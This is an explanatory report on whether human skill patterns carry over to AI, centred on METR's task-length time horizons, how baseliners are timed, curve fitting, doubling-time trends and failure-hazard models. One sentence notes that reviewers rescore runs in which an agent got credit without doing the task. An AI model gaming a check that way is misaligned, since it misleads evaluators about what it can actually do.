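# Do human skill patterns carry over to AI? Task length, tests and capability forecasts

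## What it means to measure AI against people

Measuring AI against people means describing what an AI system can do in units taken from human performance, such as how long a skilled person takes to do the same task, how people score on the same exam, or which abilities a job requires. Forecasters like these units because even a reader who has never seen a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for AI) can understand a claim like "It can do what takes a programmer a day." Such claims also seem to offer a direct basis for guessing which work AI could take over, and when.

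Two results from late 2026 show why that guess needs care. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. By then the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its staff's ordinary work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The six included the two models that top Epoch's index of general capability. The trial was small. An earlier round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The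 Epoch Brief*.

This combination would be odd in a person. Most employers would expect a programmer who can run a project alone for a week to handle a fair share of the other office work, though the programmer may be bad at some of it, such as making charts. That expectation rests on two patterns in human ability.

### Two regularities in human ability

People who can do long tasks in a field can usually do its short ones. A builder who can put up a house, for example, can hang a door. Many people who can do the short tasks can't do the long ones, so the length of the tasks someone can handle is a decent guide to their skill. Suppose a foreman orders a trade's tasks by length, from five minutes to a month, and watches one worker try them all. In the simplest case, the worker succeeds at every task up to some length and fails at every longer one, so that length summarizes the whole record.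 Real workers don't fit this pattern exactly, because they have specialities and senior people forget how to do things they once did daily. But it holds well enough that job interviewers ask mostly about the biggest project a candidate has finished.

METR's time horizon summarizes an AI system's ability in a single number. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a fitted curve gives the system a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. The number is a fair summary only to the extent that task length predicts the system's success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.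 Someone who knew only the length of those tasks would have given GPT-5 about a 50% chance on nearly all of them and been badly wrong about two-thirds. It is hard to find out whether a person's results would be much more predictable. METR runs an AI agent six times on each task, each time from a fresh start, but people remember their earlier attempts.

The other regularity is that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and they tend to do somewhat better at work. The strength of such a link is measured by a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities go together across a group. At 1, a person's place on one scale fixes their place on the other. At 0, it doesn't help predict the other, and below 0, a high place on one goes with a low place on the other. Values between 0 and 1 are weaker than they sound. If both quantities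 follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5, someone in the top half on one has a two-in-three chance of being in the top half on the other. At 0.3, the chance is 60%.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's results in quite different subjects correlated positively. Later researchers found the same with nearly every kind of mental test, even ones that seem unrelated, such as vocabulary and the mental rotation of shapes. A single dimension, called the general factor, can therefore account for much of a large table of these correlations. Each person has a position on it, and each test has a weight for how strongly its scores follow that position. The factor need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. It summarises how people differ, so an ability that everyone has to about the same degree does not show up in it.

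A law exam doesn't test whether candidates can remember yesterday's conversation with a client or notice that an email came from the wrong person. Examiners can leave these abilities out because practically everyone who could pass the exam has them. The score predicts how a new lawyer will manage in an office partly because the lawyer has these untested abilities too. When an AI system passes the same exam, we can't assume it has them.

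The items that examiners include may also carry different information about an AI than about a person. Many intelligence tests include digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat after one hearing. In people it correlates with reasoning, and because working memory often limits human thinking, a memory test gives some idea of how well a person thinks. A tape recorder can repeat any number of digits without reasoning. If something other than memory limits a system, its digit span could grow a thousandfold with little change in its other abilities.

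It seems reasonable to start with human measures, because people are the only well-studied example of general competence, language models learn from human writing, and these measures at least have a long record of use.

That is a good argument for starting with human measures, but it doesn't settle how well they apply to AI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in some important areas. Researchers call this a jagged profile, a mix of strengths and weaknesses that would be unusual in a person.

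### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Predictive validity is how well its scores predict a later outcome, such as job performance. A test can have one without the other. For example, a law firm might find that fast typists make good clerks, perhaps because years of office experience improve both typing and clerical work. A typing test would then have predictive validity, even though it doesn't measure legal judgment, as long as the firm kept hiring the same sort of people. If applicants heard about the test and took typing lessons, their scores would rise and would no longer predict who makes a good clerk.

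AI developers rarely establish either kind carefully. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024, so it does not cover the newest benchmarks.

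### Four steps from people to forecasts

A forecast that starts from human performance takes four steps:

1. Measure people.
2. Score AI systems on the same material.
3. Read the score as an ability.
4. Project that ability to jobs and dates.

Measuring people works if the right people try the tasks and the resulting number reflects how hard each task is. METR pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The baseliners are new to each task, so METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert who already knew the project would need. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, making the times too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, and the AI time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The longest tasks are often not timed, so describing one as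 "week-long" is largely a judgment. Faisal notes that most human times in METR's new suite are estimates.

An AI's score is comparable to a person's only if both get the same instructions and marking, and the answers were not in the AI's training data. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a system has trained on the answers. METR's suite consists mainly of verifiable tasks, which a program can mark quickly and automatically, and METR reports that AI systems perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead.

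An AI system's test score measures an ability only if the test has construct validity for AI systems, however well it works for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A student who can solve the problems can presumably also multiply bigger numbers, given patience. Language models at the time struggled with bigger numbers, so their AIME scores were a poor guide to how well they could multiply them.

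A test result predicts whether AI can do a job only if the tested ability makes up most of the job, or if AI with that ability also has the others the job needs. METR warns against concluding from an eight-hour horizon that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are low-context, meaning a person can do them from the written instructions without knowing a particular project or workplace. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, and often no program can score success in them. A high partial score doesn't show that a model can do the job, either. In Epoch's October round, the leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that every piece would still have had to be revised or rejected.

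Predicting when AI will reach a given horizon also requires assuming that progress will continue at the same pace. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Within two months, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered her forecast much too conservative. Forecasts based on human measures can therefore underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

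### Order, level and trend

Arguments about measuring AI against people often confuse three questions: whether the measure ranks AI systems correctly, whether it shows what they can do elsewhere, and whether its trend will continue. A measure can be good enough for one purpose but not another. For example, a bathroom scale that reads ten kilos too high still ranks a family correctly by weight, but it is no use for deciding who may ride in a lift with a weight limit.

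Something similar may be true of office work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two leaders on Epoch's index, also did best here, which is a little evidence that the ranking carries over. But it solved only 69.6% of the days, even though nine hours is far less than a week, and 13 of the models solved fewer than 20%. One missed responsibility or prohibited action fails the whole day, and many human employees would fail some days under that rule. Even so, nobody could have predicted these results from a software time horizon.

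The gap looks larger still in figures from inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success on OpenAI's and Google's internal work with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. The METR-scale estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Because those estimates were reconstructed from Epoch's index rather than measured directly, the exact ratios deserve little weight. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points to a plausible reason for such a gap, which is that models are trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards success. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

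A measure can give the wrong level but the right trend. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people moved AI horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, the calendar time in which the best horizon doubles, moved by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might still alter the doubling time.

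If horizons on real work were always a fixed fraction of those on the benchmark, a forecaster could correct for the gap by moving predicted dates later. If benchmark horizons were *c* times as long as real ones, the delay would be log₂(*c*) doubling times. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, a factor of 2.3 means a delay of a little over four months and a factor of 33 means about a year and a half, both tolerable for many purposes.

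It depends on the gap staying constant, and Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based extrapolation. A few months of data from one company cannot settle that. Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a single trend line shows them as equal progress.

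## Turning human working time into a measure of AI ability

Benchmark scores go out of date quickly. Every 2019 model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for this year's models, and the best models now score close to full marks on anything the 2019 models could partly pass, so no single benchmark score can compare the two generations. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a scale that covers both. On this scale, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, has one of 110 minutes.

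METR has to make choices at every stage of producing such a number, from picking the tasks to fitting the curve. Most of these choices change the result by a quarter or a half, but choosing whose working time to count can change it by more than a year's worth of AI progress.

### Choosing and timing the tasks

The 2025 version had 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems with eight hours allowed for each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take people one to 30 seconds. Without these short tasks, METR could hardly have measured the oldest models.

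One task that takes a person three seconds is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program that simulates share trading run 30 times faster.

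The baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and microphones to deter cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating the other baseliners' times. For the 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. It timed its own staff on the very short tasks using a purpose-built web page, because the usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much when a task takes only two seconds.

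When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. A few people take far longer than everyone else, and the geometric mean reduces their effect on the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts AI success better. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer, which would also lengthen the horizons.

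RE-Bench gave its human baseliners a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could, so the eight hours is a time limit rather than a measurement of how long the tasks take. The average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours became the pass mark. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the mark slightly.

### From passes and failures to a curve

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns their results. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then run the agent several times on each test task, eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's current procedure. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got credit without doing the task, and rescore them.

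The evaluation software makes some difference to the results. When METR changed its software in January 2026, it ran the same tasks on the old and new systems. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of that is probably chance variation between runs, and METR attributes only a small share of the change in its revised estimates to the software.

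At this point each AI has a success rate on each task, and the rates fall, untidily, as human completion time rises. METR draws a smooth curve through them:

log-odds = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human completion time, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of success. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.386. The formula uses log-odds because they can take any value, whereas a straight line fitted to percentages would eventually go above 100% or below 0%.

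Since log₂(*t*) goes up by one whenever *t* doubles, the success-duration slope, *b*, is the amount an AI's log-odds drop each time the task gets twice as long. If *t* is in minutes, *a* is the AI's log-odds on a one-minute task. Setting the log-odds to 0 and solving for *t* gives the 50% horizon, 2^(*a*/*b*), and setting them to 1.386 gives the 80% horizon, 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*).

Similar tasks tend to go well or badly together, so METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Four crossword puzzles, for instance, count as two tasks.

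The formula resembles item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In those models, a question is rated hard when few people get it right. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Its results are therefore in minutes and hours, and errors in the human times directly affect the AI's score.

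### GPT-5 as a worked example

GPT-5 is more than a year old and far behind the current models, but it is a convenient example because METR's report gave two points on its curve, enough to find the curve's two unknowns. When the report came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the 50% horizon was two hours and 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

Going from 25 minutes to 137 multiplies the time by 5.48, or 2.454 doublings, while the log-odds fall from 1.386 to 0. So *b* is 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.56 per doubling. Each time the task length doubles, GPT-5's odds of success fall to about 57% of what they were.

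An eight-hour task is 3.5 times as long as the 50% horizon, or 1.81 doublings. The log-odds of success are about −1.02, so the odds are 0.36 to 1 and the chance of success is about 26%. The same calculation for a 40-hour task gives 9%.

The curve is shallow. It predicts that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours, will finish 66% of one-hour tasks and 39% of four-hour tasks. People may well misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that an AI can finish nearly all one-hour tasks and hardly any four-hour ones.

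They are also less exact than they look. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes. With the same slope, those limits imply success rates of 17% and 39% on the eight-hour task. In January 2026, METR re-estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon on its enlarged suite and got 214 minutes, up from 138. With an unchanged slope, that would raise the predicted success rate on the eight-hour task from 26% to 34%, even though GPT-5 itself had not improved.

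The 80% horizon is slightly less trustworthy than the 50% one. METR reads both off a single curve with only two adjustable numbers, rather than estimating each separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks and the same on everything else, the best-fitting curve gets flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can then fall, according to METR's note. Horizons at higher success rates are even less reliable. GPT-5's curve reaches 99% at tasks of about half a minute, but nobody should take that figure seriously. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, by the note's estimate, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI would succeed on only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

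### Dropped failures and estimated times

People made 558 attempts at tasks in the two collections with longer tasks, and 286 succeeded. METR leaves the failed attempts out of its task times. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in three hours, and three give up after six. METR would rate it as a three-hour task, though most people would call it harder than that.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. First, estimating how the chance of success grows with time spent would take many more attempts at each task than METR could pay for. Second, many failures had causes that don't apply to an AI, such as being interrupted, getting bored, or being the wrong kind of specialist. The pay scheme made this worse, since a contractor stuck on a hard task could often earn more by guessing quickly and moving on.

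The rule distorts long tasks most, because often fewer than half the baseliners succeed at them. But ErnestScribbler's corrected horizons aren't obviously better. The correction uses only the time spent, so it can't fully separate evidence that a task is hard, such as six hours without progress, from evidence about the pay scheme, such as a guess after ten minutes.

METR estimated the length of some tasks because it had no successful baseline for them. The 2025 paper had 21 such tasks, and staff judged their length from informal test runs and similar tasks that people had completed. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

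Random errors in these estimates matter little because they mostly cancel out. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task time by a random factor, as large as the spread they saw between real baseliners, the trend hardly changed. An error shared by all the long tasks would matter more. If experts tend to overestimate how long those tasks take, the newest models' horizons would be inflated, because the long tasks are used to measure those models. Older models' horizons would stay the same, so growth would look faster than it was. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this worry about the apparent speed-up of 2025, according to METR's note.

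METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore involve only three or four minutes of work on the problem itself. This may partly explain why Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from two to 30 minutes.

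### Contractors and maintainers

All these effects are small next to the effect of familiarity. METR compared how long five real jobs from one of its own code repositories had taken the people who maintain that code and how long they took its contract baseliners. The contractors took between five and 18 times as long.

One job was to fix a plotting script that crashed because it couldn't find a file. A maintainer fixed it in five minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes were good enough to merge unchanged. Another job was described in one sentence, which said that a statistical procedure did not reweight runs. A maintainer, who presumably knew at once which lines of code it referred to, took 20 minutes. The contractor took 113 minutes and produced a fix that still needed changes, so it scored 0.25 out of 1.

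Three AI models of the time tried the same jobs. On the crashing script, GPT-4o averaged 0.35, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45 and o1 0.875. All three scored zero on every attempt at the one-sentence job. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. A time horizon is therefore closer to the time a task takes a capable person who is new to the project than to the time it takes someone who knows it.

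If the ratio held for GPT-5, its horizon of two hours and 17 minutes would shrink to between eight and 27 minutes of a maintainer's time. Five jobs from one repository are very weak evidence for this conversion, and the gap probably narrows on longer jobs because a newcomer only has to learn the code once. Which of the two times a company should use depends on the work it wants done. The contractor's time is about right for a self-contained job that the company would otherwise send to a freelancer, but it greatly overstates the AI's ability to replace someone who has kept the system running for six years.

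### The baseliners' own horizon

Kwa and colleagues also applied the same procedure to METR's baseliners, using their successes and failures in place of an AI's. They expected a human horizon of about eight hours, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on a task, but they got about an hour and a half.

Taken at face value, this would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had overtaken the professionals by the spring of 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because their contractors were paid in a way that rewarded giving up early, and some were working outside their speciality. They had dropped failed attempts for the same reasons. The human horizon also comes from a pool of people who each tried some of the tasks, so it doesn't describe any one person, whereas an AI's horizon comes from a single system that tries them all.

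The explanation is plausible, since an employee who gave up on half of all 90-minute tasks would soon lose the job. Still, the finding changes how we should interpret a 50% horizon. A "two-hour task" takes two hours for the people who succeed at it, and many of METR's baseliners didn't. An AI that succeeds half the time at that length shouldn't be compared with an imaginary professional who always succeeds.

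*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* turns this point into a new measure, the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than the baseliners. That measure doubles every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison with humans is reasonable, but the measure has two problems. It counts the results of bored or underpaid baseliners as human ability, which METR warns against. Its faster growth may also be largely a result of geometry. The measure is the point where the human and AI reliability curves cross as both fall, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way. If the human curve were 72% as steep as the AI's, each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon would move the crossing by about 3.6 doublings, which alone would shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9.

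### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

METR cares more about how fast horizons grow than about any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval for a single model's horizon is much wider, typically a factor of about two in each direction. The growth rate can be estimated more precisely because an error that all the models share hardly affects the slope of the trend.

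They also saw signs of a faster pace from 2024 onward, with o3 clearly above the long-run trend line. Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision, strengthened those signs. It enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more. The doubling times below come from METR.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
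|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (models before 2023 keep their old estimates) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting year affects the doubling time more than the task suite does, but the suite matters too. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, and it had no strict rule for which tasks to add.

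During 2026 the suite became too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. Cotra attributes the wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to how few tasks were left that the model couldn't do. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, according to METR (2026). By May METR's results page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

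Kinniment and colleagues meant their update of 20 November 2026 to raise that ceiling. It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also added more open-ended work that calls for judgment, and the models did worse on this work. Horizons grow tenfold in a year at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal gives, compared with a little more than threefold at the old seven-month rate.

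Progress has been much faster in the last few years than it was on average from 2019, but the November figure of 3.6 months doesn't show that it sped up again during 2026. That doubling time is about 110 days, which lies between the January 2026 figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time of the original plot as four months, which would make 3.6 months only a small change, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven months. The four-month figure may come from the January estimate for models since 2023, which is close to it.

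A rough check supports the new doubling time of 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5, released late in 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January estimates. The leading models now reach roughly a 40-hour week, which is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take ten and a half months, and the update came out about a year after Claude Opus 4.5. The two horizons come from different task suites, and most of the human times in the newer suite are estimates, so a worse match would not have been surprising.

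### Hours of human work, not hours of AI work

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not to how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might therefore finish a 40-hour task in much less time. An agent can also work all week on easy tasks without having a week-long horizon.

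METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. The long tasks it has in mind are more like tracking down faults in a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next problem and the work makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Even the definition of a time horizon becomes unclear when the horizon is very long. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but the tasks in METR's original suite were all self-contained. METR's note considers what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the AI can replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. None of the tasks involved a conversation with a person, so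 we can't tell from the measurements which meaning is right.

A horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs, or even of tasks, that a company can hand over to AI. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. GPT-5's curve reaches 98% only for tasks of about one minute, if the curve is meaningful at success rates that high. According to the note, doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take up more of someone's time. Measuring how much a given model would speed up a research team would require recording how long team members spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand.

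## Why longer tasks are harder, for people and for AI

METR's curve shows how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. Perhaps the AI occasionally makes random mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. In that case, halving the mistake rate would double its horizon, and running the agent again would often work. Or perhaps long tasks are more likely to include something the AI can't do at all. Running it again would then waste money, and progress would depend on which abilities it gained next.

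### A constant risk of failure

The random-slip explanation has a simple mathematical form, which Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, set out soon after METR published its first horizons. Suppose that in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, the AI has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the attempt. Statisticians call the risk of failing at a given moment, for something that hasn't failed yet, the hazard. If the hazard is constant,

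chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the human completion time and *h* is the AI's 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element, because every further *h* minutes of task halves the chance of success.

This would explain why an AI that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing one day after the other. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. How the work is divided doesn't change the risk, so a one-hour task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row, provided that failing one fails them all.

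Under this model, an agent can complete only much shorter tasks at high reliability. Its 90% horizon is about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord calculated that, at the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

The constant-hazard model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes and METR's estimate was 15, a difference well within the error. The prediction is less accurate for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR's fit gave 25. This gap is not unusual. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

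One model isn't enough to answer the question, though, because the 25 minutes is an estimate from a fitted curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the same 2025 suite with different rules about which runs to include and got a steeper curve for GPT-5. On that curve, the 80% horizon would be 29% of the 50% horizon, close to Ord's 32%.

### Letting the risk change

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's constant-hazard model on many AIs by adding one parameter, *κ*. This gives the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how machines wear out, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*). When *κ* is 1, this is Ord's formula. The risk of failure falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. *κ* was below 1 for every AI, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline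 as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard.

For GPT-5, a *κ* of 0.67 reproduces both of METR's published horizons. The table compares the success rates that follow from the three formulas.

| Human completion time | Constant hazard | Weibull, *κ* = 0.67 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.5% | 97% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
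| 1 hour | 74% | 67% | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 1 in 190,000 | 1% | 9% |

The constant-hazard curve overestimates success on short tasks and probably greatly underestimates it on long ones. Choosing between the Weibull and logistic curves is harder. Hamilton found that each curve fitted seven AI models better than the other did. The two curves' predictions are similar for tasks of medium length, where METR has most of its data, but differ ninefold at 40 hours.

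### Do people fail differently?

People's success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord calculated that a constant hazard would lower their success rate to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Hamilton's *κ* for them is 0.37, lower than for any leading AI. If a person and an AI had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

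An attractive explanation is that people notice their mistakes and fix them. Hamilton compares this to how large animals resist cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because whales evolved better ways of suppressing errors in their cells. An AI agent that works for weeks may also need better ways of suppressing its errors.

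But a slowly falling curve can also appear when nobody corrects mistakes. Suppose an AI faces two equally common kinds of task, with a half-life of ten hours on the easy kind and 30 minutes on the hard kind, and the hazard stays constant within each task. It will succeed on 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, 59% at one hour would mean 35% at two and 12% at four. The AI's curve is flatter because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the AI's hazard falls as it works.

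Ord raised this possibility in 2025, for mixtures of tasks and for mixtures of people. Zhao then proved that a mixture of constant-hazard tasks can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Such a mixture can also reproduce any Weibull curve with *κ* below 1. So Hamilton's numbers are compatible with a risk that falls, stays the same or even rises during a task.

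This also applies to the human figure, which pools strong and weak baseliners, some of whom gave up early because of how METR paid them. People may well be better than AI at recovering from mistakes, but the shape of these curves is poor evidence for it.

### Failures that belong to the task

Repeated runs are more informative because they hold the task fixed. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, six independent runs would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. In METR's data, all six had the same outcome on about two-thirds of such tasks. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, which covered 26 AIs, 83% of sets of runs had uniform outcomes, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and only task length affected the chance of success. The expected figure is itself high because most tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a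 given AI.

Whether an AI fails therefore depends in large part on which task it gets. An agent that can't work with a certain file format, for example, will fail every task that needs it, however many times it tries. This limits how much retries can improve reliability. If an agent has an even chance of solving each task and its runs are independent, three tries should solve about seven-eighths of the tasks. If it always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, three tries will still solve only half.

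Chance still plays a part, perhaps a bigger one on the longest tasks. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra counted 19 tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten only some of the time. Such inconsistency is what one would expect if the model had the necessary abilities but sometimes made mistakes.

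Zhao tried to separate the two effects by looking at how much runs of the same task agreed. If tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of one task will tend to agree, so the amount of agreement indicates how much of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. After allowing for those differences, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls as an AI works. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise.

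That conclusion further assumes, as Ord's model does, that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this because each task has only one length, so Zhao built a task that could have two lengths.

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 problems, each a chain of small sums in which every step used the previous answer and two numbers from lists in the prompt. The model attempted each problem eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, and the first 24 steps were the same in both versions. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. On another open model, gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

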